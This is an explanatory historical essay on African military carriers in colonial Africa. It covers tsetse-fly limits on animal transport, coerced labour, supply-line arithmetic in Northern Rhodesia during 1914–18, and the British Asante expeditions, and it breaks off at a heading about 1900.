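# African carriers in the colonial conquest of Africa: supply, coercion and death

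## Who were the carriers, and why did colonial armies need them?

Carriers moved food, ammunition and the wounded for colonial armies in Africa, mostly on their heads and shoulders. From the 1870s to the end of the First World War, armies used them where there was no railway or navigable river and where draft animals died. Carriers often outnumbered the soldiers. In the East African campaign of 1914–18, Britain and its allies fought for German East Africa (now mainland Tanzania, Rwanda and Burundi). On the British side, more than a million African "followers" served alongside at least 50,000 African soldiers, according to *African Manpower Statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-1918* (Hodges, 1978).

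The British army used the word "follower" for anyone who served with a force without being a soldier, including carriers, cooks, grooms and stretcher bearers. Many followers worked along a line of communication, the route and depots linking a force in the field to its base. Some signed on for wages. Soldiers, officials or chiefs took others by force, by threat or under a law that gave them no choice, a practice called impressment. The figure of one million probably counts some people more than once, because it adds up engagements, or terms of service, and a villager on short contracts could serve several.

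### The fly and the ox

Elsewhere, an army of the period would have moved its stores on mules or ox wagons, but the tsetse fly ruled this out over much of tropical Africa. The fly feeds on blood and carries trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that cause trypanosomiasis, also called nagana in livestock, from a Zulu word for powerless or useless. It picks up the parasites from an infected animal, often wild game, and most kinds multiply inside the fly before it bites its next host. It can also carry parasites directly to another animal on its mouthparts if it breaks off one meal and soon starts another. *The animal trypanosomiases and their chemotherapy*, a veterinary review, reports that horseflies and stable flies can spread one of the species in the same way. Infected horses, mules and donkeys become feverish and anaemic and lose weight, and some of the parasites also attack the nervous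 system, so that the animal staggers, collapses and often dies (Raftery, Gummery and colleagues, 2025, *Equine trypanosomiasis, a systematic review and meta‐analyses*).

Tsetse flies live between about 15° north and 29° south, across some 10 million square kilometres and 37 of today's countries, according to *Trypanosome Infection in Cattle and Associated Vectors in Etang District of Gambella*. Some species keep to forest, some to riverbanks and some to savannah woodland, and people kept cattle successfully between these "fly belts". An army could not stay in the gaps because its road had to run from the base to the front, and a single belt across that road was enough to infect its draught animals.

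When war broke out in 1914, some 600 miles of tsetse fly country, with no significant gap, lay between the railway in Northern Rhodesia, now Zambia, and the German border. *War, Mobilisation and Colonial Crisis in Northern Rhodesia, 1914-1916* (Yorke, 2016) describes an early wartime experiment with ox transport. The authorities sent 600 oxen north towards the border post of Abercorn, drawing 30 wagons loaded with 100 tons of stores, and all the oxen died on the journey.

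Further north the animals failed more slowly. The entomologist W. A. Lamborn (1917) spent much of 1916 walking the army's supply roads in German East Africa looking for tsetse, and reported what he saw to the Colonial Office. One convoy officer told him that about 60 of his 750 oxen dropped out on every nine-day trip. At that rate, a convoy without replacements would lose half its oxen in about eleven weeks. Some of these losses were avoidable. In May Lamborn had warned that flies infested the bush north of one river camp, and had advised the army to clear a little of it, move the track and graze the oxen to the south. When he returned in late June, fully half the cattle there were feeding in the infested bush.

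The losses continued. Lamborn's report, held at the Public Record Office in London, describes 300 dead horses at one spot on the roadside that July. By the time he resigned in November, most of the mounted men were on foot and motor lorries had almost replaced the ox convoys. He had also concluded that the army was spreading tsetse flies, which had followed the transport into thinly wooded country where he would not have expected them. Cattle were dying on a government farm at Morogoro where they had thrived for years.

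Lamborn was sure that trypanosomiasis had killed most of the dead animals, though he could not test them. Hard marching, poor grazing and other infections probably helped kill many of the army's animals. In the modern tsetse-borne outbreaks that Raftery and colleagues pooled, only about 12 per cent of sick horses, mules and donkeys died, though the evidence is thin and drugs for the disease were available. A letter from the front in the trade paper Commercial Motor in April 1917 said that crossing a fly belt meant losing a quarter of the horses in one day. That is hard to believe as a death toll from trypanosomiasis, which takes longer than a day to kill, but it gives an idea of how lorry drivers saw animal transport.

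### Paths, mud and lorries

Lorries could run in tsetse country, but they needed roads, which were lacking partly because of the fly. Lawrence Wallace, the Administrator of Northern Rhodesia, explained that nobody had ever made a road fit for wheels along the route to the border because no draft animal could live there. In East Africa the ordinary road was a footpath. Greiner (2022), in *Colonial Schemes and African Realities*, quotes a British official who described it as some ten inches wide, worn into the grass by walkers, and liable to vanish within a few months if people stopped using it, especially in the rains. Two European road projects, the Mackinnon Road, begun inland from Dar es Salaam in 1877, and the Stevenson Road in what is now Zambia, both petered out early, the first partly because local people were reluctant to build and maintain it. German officials resumed road building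 after 1891, but nearly all their schemes failed. German East Africa's two railway lines reached their railheads only in 1911 and 1914.

1914-1918-online's *Carrier Corps* (2015) notes that rain turned the narrow paths into pools of mud that stopped both animals and vehicles. In January 1918 it took about 700 carriers to haul one convoy across the Chikukwe Swamp in a day, through more than two feet of water. The lorry driver's letter in Commercial Motor describes a smaller and probably more typical case, in which a twelve-mile road from a railhead to a supply dump had become so bad that the army moved its lorries to the far end and used carriers for the twelve miles between. In Northern Rhodesia the army also pushed a motor road towards the border, but the rains could close it, and Yorke reports that Wallace regarded it only as a safeguard in case other transport failed. Motor transport shortened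 the distance that people had to carry loads, but it seldom removed the need for carriers.

### The caravan trade

When German forces began their conquest in 1889, a large transport industry already existed. The Nyamwezi of central Tanzania had been sending caravans of ivory to the coast since the early nineteenth century, and traders from Zanzibar and the coastal towns had moved inland with cloth and guns. Most of the traffic followed three corridors. One ran from the northern coast past Kilimanjaro towards Lake Victoria, one from the towns opposite Zanzibar to Lake Tanganyika, and one from Kilwa and Lindi to Lake Nyasa (Lake Malawi). Each corridor was a network of paths, and caravan leaders chose among them according to food prices, water, tolls and fighting.

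Caravans relied on the people living along their routes, who dug wells, ran markets, housed travellers and hired out extra workers. On the central route they also charged a toll, *hongo*, usually paid in imported cloth. Quarrels over the toll could end in battle, and hungry porters raided village stores. A route's survival depended on food. Greiner cites a branch through south-central Tanzania that lost its importance after the 1840s, when its villages could no longer feed the caravans and the traffic moved to Ugogo. An army marching the same paths with thousands more people to feed would face the same limit.

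Rockel (2000) argues in *A Nation of Porters* that most of the porters were free wage workers, although a minority were slaves or former slaves. His evidence is that their labour responded to market conditions. Demand rose through the second half of the century, and caravan operators could meet it only by offering adequate wages and respecting the customs porters had built up around the work. Many made a career of it. In *Those Were Difficult Days Indeed*, Greiner (2022) describes a man known on the road as Pagazikubwa, roughly "great porter", who in 1906 was on his seventeenth journey with a European and had made seven more for Indian merchants. Another porter, Sabatele, drew a German ethnologist a map of his travels, which covered at least 2,300 kilometres one way.

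Colonial rule did not end this trade at once. Through the 1890s, caravans with about 100,000 porters a year still reached the coast of German East Africa. The state hired porters from the same labour market. Around 1900, almost 8,000 porters worked for it between the coast and the interior, and an unrecorded number of villagers also carried for inland posts. Further south, in what became Zambia, people had also carried trade goods along routes to both the Atlantic and the Indian Ocean. Gewald (2015), in *Forged in the Great War*, puts the average load there at no more than 20 kilograms and a day's march at 25 kilometres at most.

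### What changed when an army was the employer

Colonial armies took over the trade's methods, and sometimes its workers, but they could not always hire enough people and often did not try. During the conquest of 1889–93, German officers filled their columns with prisoners of war, seized villagers, and men whom they forced chiefs to hand over. Official records could disguise this coercion. The station at Kilimatinde, in central Tanzania, reported 1,200 "volunteers" for journeys to the coast in 1898, but Greiner believes most were chained convicts and men performing labour as tribute.

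Still, the free caravan trade and coerced colonial porterage overlapped. From 1895 a government depot in Dar es Salaam recruited experienced porters. For the 19-day march to Mpwapwa, it paid them more than commercial caravans did, and about as much as a plantation worker in Dar es Salaam earned in a month. But officials also drafted villagers along the way, so hired and conscripted men marched together, and the same soldiers flogged both.

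An army that could force men to serve did not have to offer competitive wages. In March 1915 the British in the East Africa Protectorate (now Kenya) set the wage of coast porters, whose experience they valued, at 15 rupees a month. A law permitting conscription followed in August. In September, Hodges reports, the British cut the wage of an ordinary follower to 5 rupees under pressure from white settlers who did not want to compete for labour. Followers also received rations, but a dock worker in Mombasa was earning around 30 rupees a month.

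Military carriers usually bore loads of 50 to 60 lb (23 to 27 kg), slightly lighter than the 60 to 70 lb common in the caravan trade. German rules for official caravans set a limit of 65 lb, later reduced to 60. Official timetables assumed marches of about 20 kilometres a day, with a day's rest after every six, but the army could ignore them. Its training handbook in German East Africa recommended practice marches of 40 or even 60 kilometres, and one officer's diaries from the late 1890s record daily marches of 38 to 45. A trade porter who found his load or employer unbearable had some room to bargain. Mohamed Mbenju, whom historians interviewed in the 1960s about German rule, described carrying under the askari, the colony's African soldiers, differently: "If it were too heavy for you, you carried it until you died."

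Trade caravans were ambushed too, but a military column was itself a target. On a footpath it marched in single file and could stretch for several kilometres, and thorn bush on either side kept soldiers from walking alongside to protect the loads. On 17 August 1891 warriors of the Hehe, a people of south-central Tanzania, caught such a column near Iringa and killed 10 European officers, 290 soldiers and 200 porters. In the longer campaigns of the First World War, disease was a far greater danger to carriers than bullets.

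### Kinds of work

First-line carriers marched with the fighting troops. The British classed some of them as "gun porters", who carried machine guns, ammunition, signal equipment, mortars, shells or the parts of a dismantled mountain gun. Gun porters and stretcher bearers formed a sort of elite. Both were earning 15 rupees a month by 1917, and unlike ordinary carriers they had boots and a uniform of sorts. Hodges thinks the danger may even have added to their standing, and that carrying a gun into action had a more obvious purpose than the endless trudge behind the lines.

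Most of the work was on lines of communication, where carriers took food and stores from one depot to the next and other carriers might pick them up. Of roughly 50,000 people from the east and north-east of Northern Rhodesia who served, Hodges estimates that 8,000 went with the fighting forces and 30,000 worked on the lines of communication. The other 12,000 were canoemen, who paddled loads of 120 to 300 lb through the Bangweulu swamps to carriers on the far side. Hodges also cites a much higher count of 79,000, with 24,000 in the first line.

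Behind the depots, many villagers did short jobs, often close to home and for a season or less. They brought in grain and firewood, repaired roads and built bridges. British records list about 218,000 casual labourers among some 932,000 followers in East Africa, and including people on short contracts raises the share to about half. Uganda alone had 120,000 "job porters", described in an official return as "not organized".

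The records also use "carrier" for people who did very different jobs. In the books of the Carrier Corps, the popular name for the British military labour force in East Africa, a carrier might be a load bearer, cook, groom, tailor, carpenter, interpreter, armed scout or member of the carrier police, whose job was to stop the others from deserting. Totals for carriers therefore include nearly every kind of military labour.

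Most of the people in these records were men, but in Nyasaland, now Malawi, "some women and children" appear among the road workers, woodcutters' carriers and food carriers. Gewald writes that the armies pressed young women as well as young men into service as *tenga tenga*, the local name for war carriers. Neither source gives a number, and women and children appear in the Nyasaland record only in local work. How many women and children marched with the columns is unknown.

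### The campaigns in order

Carriers served in dozens of colonial wars. The largest effort by far was the East African campaign. According to Anderson's *J C Smuts and J L van Deventer*, two South African generals commanded the British side during most of the offensives. Jan Smuts commanded from February 1916 to January 1917, and Jacob van Deventer from May 1917 to the end.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
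| 1873–74 | Britain fights the kingdom of Asante, in today's Ghana; further expeditions follow in 1895–96 and 1900 |
| 1880s and 1890s | France conquers much of the West African interior; King Leopold II of Belgium takes control of the Congo basin |
| 1889–93 | Germany seizes the coast and many inland strongholds of German East Africa, though fighting continues |
| 1905–07 | Maji Maji War: German forces put down a rising in the south-east of the colony |
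| August 1914 | The East African campaign begins |
| March 1916 | British forces under Smuts invade German East Africa from the north |
| May 1916 | General Edward Northey's force advances from Northern Rhodesia and Nyasaland |
| March–August 1917 | The mass levy, a British conscription drive for carriers, sweeps the East Africa Protectorate |
| November 1918 | The campaign ends in Northern Rhodesia, after a late German invasion |

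## How much could a line of carriers deliver?

The further carriers walked, the more of their load they ate. Oxen could not survive on the 600 miles between the railway and the German border, and Wallace, Northern Rhodesia's Administrator, worked out how quickly the carriers' consumption would limit an army there. Yorke reports Wallace's assumptions and results, and the arithmetic between them is easy to reconstruct.

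### Wallace's calculation

Wallace's carrier takes a net load of 60 lb, plus his blanket and cooking pots. He walks 15 miles a day, seven days a week, and eats 2½ lb of meal a day. If he eats only from his load, it lasts 24 days, enough to walk 12 days out and 12 back. At 180 miles from base, he needs all his remaining food for the return journey and can deliver none of it.

To supply anyone further away, the army needs relays. Wallace divided the route into sections of 75 miles, or five days' walk. A carrier who walks one section and back takes ten days and eats 25 lb of his 60 lb load, so he delivers 35 lb, or 7/12 of it. In effect, seven of every twelve carriers carry stores and five carry food for all twelve. At the end of the section, new carriers make up full loads from whatever has arrived, and eat 5/12 of it on their own section. After *n* sections, (7/12)ⁿ of the original weight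 arrives.

The number of carriers an army needs depends on whether they can get food along the road. Suppose first that they can, and that the army wants one ton (2,240 lb) delivered every day. A ton makes 37⅓ loads of 60 lb. At 150 miles the round trip takes 20 days, so the army needs 37⅓ × 20, or about 750 carriers, and the number rises in proportion to the distance.

If there is no food on the road, the quickest method is to count what the carriers eat. To deliver one ton a day after *n* sections, (12/7)ⁿ tons must leave the base each day. The carriers eat all of it except the last ton. A ton of meal feeds 896 people for a day at 2½ lb each, so:

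carriers needed = 896 × [(12/7)ⁿ − 1]

A 600-mile line has eight sections, and (12/7)⁸ is about 74.6. So nearly 75 tons would have to leave the railway every day for one ton to reach the border, and about 66,000 carriers would eat the rest.

| Distance from base | Share that arrives, by the formula | Carriers with food on the road (Wallace) | Carriers without food on the road (Wallace) | Carriers without food on the road (formula) |
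|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 miles | 34% | 750 | 1,800 | 1,737 |
| 300 miles | 12% | 1,500 | 7,150 | 6,842 |
| 450 miles | 3.9% | 2,250 | 23,300 | 21,845 |
| 600 miles | 1.3% | 3,000 | 71,000 | 65,934 |

The formula's totals are about 4 to 7 per cent lower than Wallace's. It also gives the share of the weight arriving at 450 miles as about 1/25, compared with his 1/27. Rounding probably explains both differences. After two sections, 49/144 of the weight remains, slightly more than a third. If Wallace rounded this to a third, the shares arriving at the four distances become 1/3, 1/9, 1/27 and 1/81, and the number of carriers needed is within 1 per cent of his totals.

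The sources also differ on where the 1/27 applies, though this matters less. Yorke's version puts it at Kasama, the main supply depot, which was 450 miles from the railway and 150 miles short of the border. In a letter of February 1916, as Gewald quotes it, Wallace gives the same fraction for the border itself, but by Wallace's own method it fits Kasama.

According to Hodges, carriers from Uganda on the road to Tabora, in the interior of German East Africa, were well aware in 1916 that they had become "porters who carry the food of the porters who carry the food".

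### Food along the road

No other assumption matters as much as whether food is available on the road. At 600 miles, Wallace's line needs about 24 times as many carriers without it as with it. The number of carriers rises in proportion to the distance when there is food on the road, but without it every extra 75 miles multiplies the weight that must leave the base by about 1.7.

Where a line could get no food along the way, the total is also very sensitive to the other assumptions. In January 1916, people who knew the frontier told General Northey, the new British commander there, that in a month a carrier ate the weight of his load. That implies a ration of 2 lb a day, which would cut the formula's total at 600 miles from about 66,000 carriers to 28,000. If carriers ate 2½ lb a day but carried only 50 lb, the lower end of the usual military load, the army would need about 228,000. Where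 villages could feed the carriers, the lighter load would raise the total only from 3,000 to about 3,600, and the size of the ration would not affect it. Real lines needed more people than these figures, because the calculation leaves out rest days, sickness, desertion and theft.

Northern Rhodesia could not have supplied 71,000 carriers for long. Its eastern half had about 80,000 men available, and Wallace found that if more than a third of them (about 27,000) were away at once, cultivation suffered and the army lost food it needed. On his figures, 27,000 carriers could deliver nearly nine tons a day to the border if food was available along the road, but less than half a ton if it was not. In early 1916 he estimated that the border needed at least three tons a day, then heard that it needed nearer five. The line could therefore work only if most of the carriers' food came from places along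 the way.

In practice it usually did. Hodges notes that supplies could join the line at any point, and that there was only one occasion when the whole line had to be fed from its base. So the figure of 71,000 represents a danger the authorities were trying to avoid. By the formula, each pound of meal bought at Kasama saved sending about 25 lb from the railway, and each pound bought at the border saved nearly 75 lb. Commanders elsewhere who relied on carriers had the same incentive to take food from the country they crossed.

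This solution had a weakness, because the carriers could use up the food. The plateau in the north-east had no more than three people per square mile, and much of it produced only a small surplus. Yorke points out that feeding the carriers on their way to the border posts was a bigger problem than feeding the several hundred troops there. Wallace later wrote that in 1915 the country had not yet been "quite denuded of its share of food", and carriers could still keep the troops supplied. By January 1916, officials expected local stores to run short before the end of the rains. Wallace asked the governor of Nyasaland to open a much shorter supply route from Lake Nyasa, but the governor refused because Nyasaland was already importing food and its own transport was under severe strain.

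Then Northey's offensive began in May, and the army ate much more than planned. A Major Byas had estimated that the campaign would need 3,924,000 lb of food in its first year, but the army used almost that much in six months. In June 1916 alone it issued 385,000 lb, or nearly six tons a day. On Wallace's figures, carrying that much 600 miles on foot, with no food available along the way, would have taken about 400,000 carriers, more than three times the number of taxable men in the eastern half of the territory. Villages along the road and the new canoe route must have supplied most of it.

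As the troops advanced, the supply line grew longer. By August 1916 Wallace was finding men to carry supplies as much as 130 miles into German territory, and by October the distance was 200 miles. If the carriers found no food across the border, about four pounds of supplies would have had to reach the border for every pound delivered 200 miles beyond it. Wallace warned the military that transport would be "fairly safe" only if the canoes and lorries kept running through the rains and Northern Rhodesia did not have to supply the lines further north as well. He wrote that otherwise the men could not be found.

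### Depots and caches

Yorke judges that depots did relatively little to solve the problem of feeding the carriers. Stocking them with grain from nearby villages saved a great deal of carrying, but when the grain came from the railway, the carriers who brought it had already eaten part of the load.

In theory, closely spaced depots could have helped more. A 75-mile section wastes carrying capacity, because a carrier's load gets lighter each day as he eats, and he carries the food for his return journey all the way to the far end. With a depot every 15 miles, carriers would walk out one day and back the next, eat 5 lb, and deliver 11/12 of their loads. After 40 such stages, about 1/32 of the original weight would reach the border, instead of 1/75, and the line would need about 28,000 carriers instead of 66,000 to deliver the same ton. That is still more than nine times the number needed with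 food available on the road.

It would also have meant setting up and running some 40 depots in a region where government stations were about 100 miles apart. By the end of 1915, Northern Rhodesia had 76 district officers, down from 102 before the war. Armies had used staged transport before, including the British in Asante in 1895–96, but over much shorter distances.

Explorers had already thought about how to avoid carrying return food all the way out. *The Art of Travel*, Galton's Victorian handbook, explained how a traveller could cross barren country with the help of porters and caches. A man travelling alone must turn back when he has eaten half his food. If he starts with one porter, both eat from the porter's pack until half the food in it is gone, then divide the rest equally. They bury one share for the traveller's return, and the porter eats the other on his way home. The traveller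 goes on with his own pack untouched.

More porters extend the range. In Galton's worked example, four men set out, two turn back at the first stopping point and one at the second, and the last man goes on to a third. To save food, the leader sends back the smallest group that can safely travel alone, as soon as the party has eaten half of that group's supplies. Galton suggested rehearsing the journey with sticks planted 50 yards apart as halting places.

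Like Wallace's relay, Galton's scheme uses most of the people to feed the few who go furthest. But it only had to get a traveller out and back once. He delivered nothing, and the caches could stay empty afterwards. An army needed another ton the next day, so each group of porters would have had to set out again as soon as it got back. Burying food for the return journey could reduce waste, but it could not supply the extra food that a permanent line consumed.

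### The canoe route

Heavy loads were better moved by water. In late 1915 J. E. Hughes, a hunter, trader and former government official, persuaded local people to take him by canoe through the Bangweulu swamps, and reached the Luapula River after a fortnight. In January 1916 he made a trial run for the government with about ten tons of stores, mostly biscuits, and all his canoes arrived safely.

On the full route to Kasama, carriers took the loads 70 miles from the railway at Ndola to the Luapula, canoes took them about 400 miles by river and swamp, and other carriers took them the last 30 miles. E. H. B. Goodall, the official in charge, eventually registered 2,000 canoes and over 12,000 paddlers. He developed two routes through the swamps for different water levels, and a new channel linked the river to one of the lakes. When some paddlers stole meal and made up the weight with sand, officials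 weighed the loads at both ends.

A man alone in a small canoe could move 120 lb, twice a carrier's load, and five or six men in a large one could move half a ton. Crews who finished the round trip within a month earned a bonus. The paddlers received a cash allowance for food, and many came from fishing communities in the swamps. Even if a lone paddler had eaten Wallace's ration from his cargo for a whole month, he would still have delivered 45 of his 120 lb. On foot, over the same 400 miles with no food available along the way, only about 1/18 of the weight would have arrived.

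Gewald reports that the canoes moved nearly 70,000 loads, averaging 25 kilograms each, between January 1916 and February 1917. That is about four tons a day, close to what Wallace had thought the border needed. Yet Yorke does not think the route was decisive in relieving the carriers, and the number of people it used helps to explain why. Carrying four tons a day to Kasama on foot would have taken about 9,000 carriers if they could get food along the road, or 93,000 if they could not. The canoe route had 12,000 registered paddlers, though they did not all work at once, and in June 1916 it also used 3,000 to 4,000 carriers between Ndola and the Luapula. It therefore needed far fewer people than a line without food, but probably not many fewer than a line that villages could feed. Its main advantages were that it took pressure off the villages along the road and brought in swamp communities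 that had avoided government work. It also ended 30 miles short of Kasama, and from there everything still had to go another 150 miles to the border.

### The lorries

Lorries saved far more labour per machine, but there were never enough of them. The authorities bought cars through South Africa and converted them to carry 700 lb each, plus a driver and his kit. During 1916 workers cut an earth road from the railway to the border, built bridges, and laid soft stone in the wheel tracks along about 80 miles of sand.

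Wallace reported in March 1916 that the army hoped to deliver 2,000 lb a day to Kasama with 26 cars. Each car would need about nine days for the round trip, so it would deliver an average of 77 lb a day, little more than one carrier's load. But a carrier would need 60 days for the trip, even if he could get food on the road. On Wallace's figures, it would take 2,000 carriers to deliver the same weight, or about 77 for each car. If carriers could not get food on the road, each car would replace around 800 of them.

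The 26 cars would deliver less than one ton a day, but the army needed up to five, which would have required nearly 150 cars. Running costs alone were £70 to £80 a ton. Pay, food allowance and canoe hire for the 400-mile water stage came to only about £8 a ton for a lone paddler in a small canoe. Wallace knew that lorries would cost much more than carriers as long as the carriers could live off the country they passed through. He still wanted lorries because he feared that the next harvest in the north would be poor.

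Gewald estimates that the lorries carried no more than 5 per cent of the total. In August 1916 Wallace suggested giving them up before any other transport once the urgent need had passed. The invading troops had begun to eat food from German East Africa, and in February 1917 Wallace reported that motor traffic on the road had stopped. The most useful cars had gone to Northey, and the rest, mostly wrecks, were in storage by the railway at Kashitu.

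## How were carriers found for three British expeditions against Asante?

Wallace's calculation assumed that carriers would stay with their loads. In January 1874, on the Gold Coast (now part of Ghana), thousands left theirs, and a British army came close to failure. It was marching from the port of Cape Coast to Kumasi, the capital of the inland kingdom of Asante. The road was about 145 miles long, ran mostly through forest, and crossed the River Pra roughly halfway. Britain sent two more expeditions over much the same route, in 1895–96 and 1900. The British found carriers in a different way for each of the three expeditions.

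### The shortage of January 1874

An Asante army invaded the British protectorate around Cape Coast in early 1873. *The Third Anglo-Asante War, 1873–1874* (Miller 2021) reports that it did serious harm to the Fante, the people of that coast. *A Narrative of the Ashanti War* (London, 1874) describes ruined villages and fields along the road inland, and hundreds of starving refugee families in Cape Coast. General Sir Garnet Wolseley arrived in October, and by the end of the year the invaders had withdrawn across the Pra. He then planned to march on Kumasi with three battalions from Britain.

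Wolseley had to finish before the spring rains, which could trap the Europeans inland and bring fever. So he kept the battalions on their ships until the road, camps and stores were ready. The government had sent out a railway, but the army could not lay it in the terrain. According to Benson's *The Anglo-Ashanti Wars* (2021), Wolseley decided to use 8,500 Fante carriers. The *Narrative* reports that 17,000 Fante in all worked as carriers or road-makers, and that nearly 6,000 of them deserted.

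Low pay probably does not explain the desertions. Carriers were due a shilling a day and an allowance for food. A British private also earned a shilling, and a soldier in the West India Regiments, the British army's black regiments from the Caribbean, earned ninepence. Nor did the Fante object to carrying as such. As far as Mansu, about 34 miles inland, most of the carriers were women, whom the *Narrative* calls active and willing. People deserted when officers told them to take their loads on to the frontier.

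The *Narrative* blames the trouble on cowardice and claims that Fante men hid because they feared the British would make them fight. They had some reason to fear this. In November, after a battle at Abrakrampa, Wolseley had ordered men from Cape Coast into the bush to look for the Asante army, with other African troops driving them on from behind. Kilby, in *The Anglo-Asante War of 1873-1874*, finds much of what the British wrote about the war biased or incomplete, and concludes that the Fante deserve a considerably better reputation than these accounts gave them.

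### How the transport broke down

The fullest account of the crisis is in *The History of the First West India Regiment* (1885) by Ellis, who was there as a junior officer of the regiment. The first British battalion began landing on 1 January and the second on the 3rd. Together they took all the available carriers, leaving none for the third, the 23rd Royal Welsh Fusiliers.

On 4 January the 1st West India Regiment posted a ring of sentries around Cape Coast, a town of about 10,000 people. Inside the ring, armed police seized all the able-bodied men except the canoemen, whom the army presumably needed to land its stores. Ellis calls the operation "entirely successful", and half of the Fusiliers marched off the next morning. But within a day or two large numbers of carriers dropped their loads on the road and fled, and the army had to put Fusiliers back on their ship. Ellis implies that the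 whole battalion went back. The *Narrative* gives the number as 200, which fits better, since a detachment later marched to Kumasi.

Wolseley appealed to the two West India regiments, and both volunteered to carry supplies as well as their weapons. On 12 January, 78 of their men and 140 soldiers of the 42nd Highlanders left Mansu at three in the morning, each with a 50 lb load in addition to his rifle and equipment. Another 94 West India soldiers set out with loads the next day. The Highlanders carried loads for only a day or two, because their officers thought the work unfit for white men in that climate. The West India soldiers continued to march, carry and guard convoys, on half rations from 8 January.

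Meanwhile the Fante carriers were leaving "by whole tribes". The army gave orders to shoot anyone who tried to desert, though Ellis does not mention anyone being shot. It also sent soldiers to find replacements. On 9 January one company set out for the Ekumfi district at half past one in the morning to round up carriers, presumably to reach the villages before people could get away. Other parties went out on the 17th and 18th, one to a place 20 miles east of Mansu. By 18 January the army had enough carriers, and the main advance began.

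Ellis gives his own regiment most of the credit for this recovery, in a book that argues for raising more regiments like it. In his despatch from Kumasi, printed in The London Gazette in March 1874, Wolseley instead praised Lieutenant-Colonel Colley, whom he had put in charge of both the transport and the road. He also thanked the navy for lending him Kroomen, West African seamen, as carriers.

The soldiers' loads were small compared with what the army needed. The 218 men who left Mansu on 12 January carried less than five tons, while 8,500 carriers with the same loads could have moved 190 tons. The soldiers probably kept the forward posts supplied through the worst days, and Wolseley thanked the West India regiments for it before he left. But the army could not resume its advance until it had more carriers, and Ellis himself attributes the renewed advance to the number of carriers his regiment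 had driven in from the villages.

The shortage held up the advance for nearly two weeks. The whole operation lasted eight weeks, from the first landing to the departure of the last European battalion.

### Carriers under fire

North of the Pra, the carriers came within reach of the Asante army. On 31 January, while Wolseley fought at Amoaful, a large party carrying reserve ammunition heard the firing and stopped. Men of the 1st West India Regiment took them on to Insarfu, a village already crowded with frightened carriers and wounded soldiers. The first convoy to leave there for the front ran into an ambush and fell back. A second attempt got the ammunition through.

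On the same day, Asante fighters fired on a convoy carrying money near the village of Dompoassi. The carriers dropped the boxes and ran to Fomena, the nearest post (Ellis spells it Fommanah), where they raised the alarm. The escort returned fire, then stayed to guard the boxes because there were too many for the soldiers to carry by themselves. A relief party found the money safe.

Two days later, at about half past eight in the morning, the Asante attacked Fomena. Its garrison was about 140 West India soldiers and African irregulars, with two dozen European convalescents in the hospital. The attackers came from every side, entered the southern part of the village and set it alight. The defenders pulled down houses around the stockade to clear a field of fire. The shooting died down by about one o'clock. Ellis lists six wounded from his regiment and three from the irregulars, and Captain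 North was also badly hurt.

This small fight stopped the convoys for several days because the carriers refused to move, though officers had managed to get them going again after earlier ambushes. Ellis describes the carriers as panicking, but the danger was real. On 3 February the Asante fired on another convoy on the same stretch of road and wounded two of its escort of a sergeant and three men.

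The halt did not stop Wolseley from taking Kumasi, as he had already passed Fomena. On 2 February he left his tents and baggage at a fortified post so that he could move faster. He entered the city on the evening of the 4th, burned it, and set off back to the coast on the 6th. To stay longer, he would have needed the convoys that had stopped behind him. Carriers were still scarce on the way back, and the rearguard could not finish clearing one post north of the Pra until 20 February.

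### Chiefs, gangs and withheld pay, 1895–96

In November 1895 the British government decided to send another force to Kumasi, the Asante capital, to make King Prempeh accept a British official there. This time the search for carriers began well before the troops arrived. The Colonial Office told the governor of the Gold Coast that the expedition would need 10,000 carriers. About 5,500 were already at work on the road by 13 December, according to the *Precis of the Ashanti Expedition, 1895-6*, which Reade compiled for the War Office in 1897 after serving on the expedition.

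On that day the colony passed a compulsory labour ordinance that required each king to supply carriers in proportion to the size of his people, at a fixed rate of pay. Under the ordinance, the number of carriers passed 8,000 by 21 December and 14,000 by 14 January.

The army organised the carriers into companies of 800, each made up of 40 gangs of 20. As far as possible, the people in a company came from the same chiefdom or district, and their own kings and chiefs served as paid superintendents. The army first tried zinc tags numbered from 1 to 12,000, but that did not work. Instead, each carrier wore a numbered armlet in the company's colour and a tin ticket with the number of his gang. A gang always worked together, and all its members were responsible for its loads. Its headman took a list of the loads to the next station and brought back a receipt, which the gang needed to claim its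 pay.

The basic wage was still a shilling a day, as in 1874, with threepence for food. This time, however, the army paid only the food money as carriers worked and held back their wages until it discharged them, to discourage desertion. A carrier who worked from 13 December to 8 February would have been owed nearly £3 by the end, and presumably stood to lose it by leaving early.

These rules also helped a small staff manage many people. The Army Service Corps, which ran both transport and supplies, had only 12 officers and borrowed seven more for the transport. That was too few to put one in charge of every company, so the chiefs and headmen must have done much of the daily supervision. Whole groups had left together in 1874, but now the leaders of such groups had wages of their own to lose.

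Most carriers on the supply line also stayed well away from Kumasi. The army divided the road from Cape Coast to its advanced depot at Kwisa into five stages, and each gang worked back and forth on one of them. Reade's table for 14 January, when the main force was several marches beyond Kwisa, shows where everyone was:

| Work | Carriers |
|---|---:|
| Moving stores between Cape Coast and the Pra | 4,800 |
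| Moving stores between the Pra and Kwisa | 2,600 |
| With the troops, including 2,000 in the supply column | 5,356 |
| Carrying sick people in hammocks along the road | 1,720 |
| Hammock bearers from Sierra Leone | 400 |
| **Total** | **14,876** |

According to Reade's appendix, the force numbered 2,042, including officers, medical staff and a few civilians. At the peak, there were about 7.3 carriers for each member. The average over the whole operation was 9,640 carriers a day, or 4.7 for each member. The force figure excludes the African levies, local fighters raised for the campaign. Including the 861 who served with the main column would lower the peak ratio to about 5.1.

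Only a minority of the carriers worked directly for the troops' units, while half moved stores along the road behind the force. The 2nd West Yorkshire Regiment had 766 carriers for 420 officers and men, fewer than two each. These carriers moved its baggage, spare ammunition and three days' food. One carrier took the kits of two ordinary soldiers, while each regimental officer had two carriers for his kit and cooking utensils. The Gold Coast and Lagos Constabulary, African troops under British officers, had 400 carriers for about 600 men.

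They could not have done so on this scale if they had needed to carry their own food from the coast. At the ration Wallace later assumed in Northern Rhodesia, 14,876 people would have eaten more than 16 tons a day. The army stocked biscuit and meat for 4,000 carriers at several depots on or beyond the Pra, but found that local food was also on sale there. It gave most carriers cash to buy local food and used up the surplus rations on the way home.

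The planners also prepared for the carriers to panic and flee together. North of the Pra, they at first placed the depots close enough together that such a flight would not cut off supplies entirely. This plan was never tested, because nobody attacked. Prempeh's envoys offered his submission while the force was still marching, and the force entered Kumasi unopposed on 17 January.

### Carriers from across Africa, 1900

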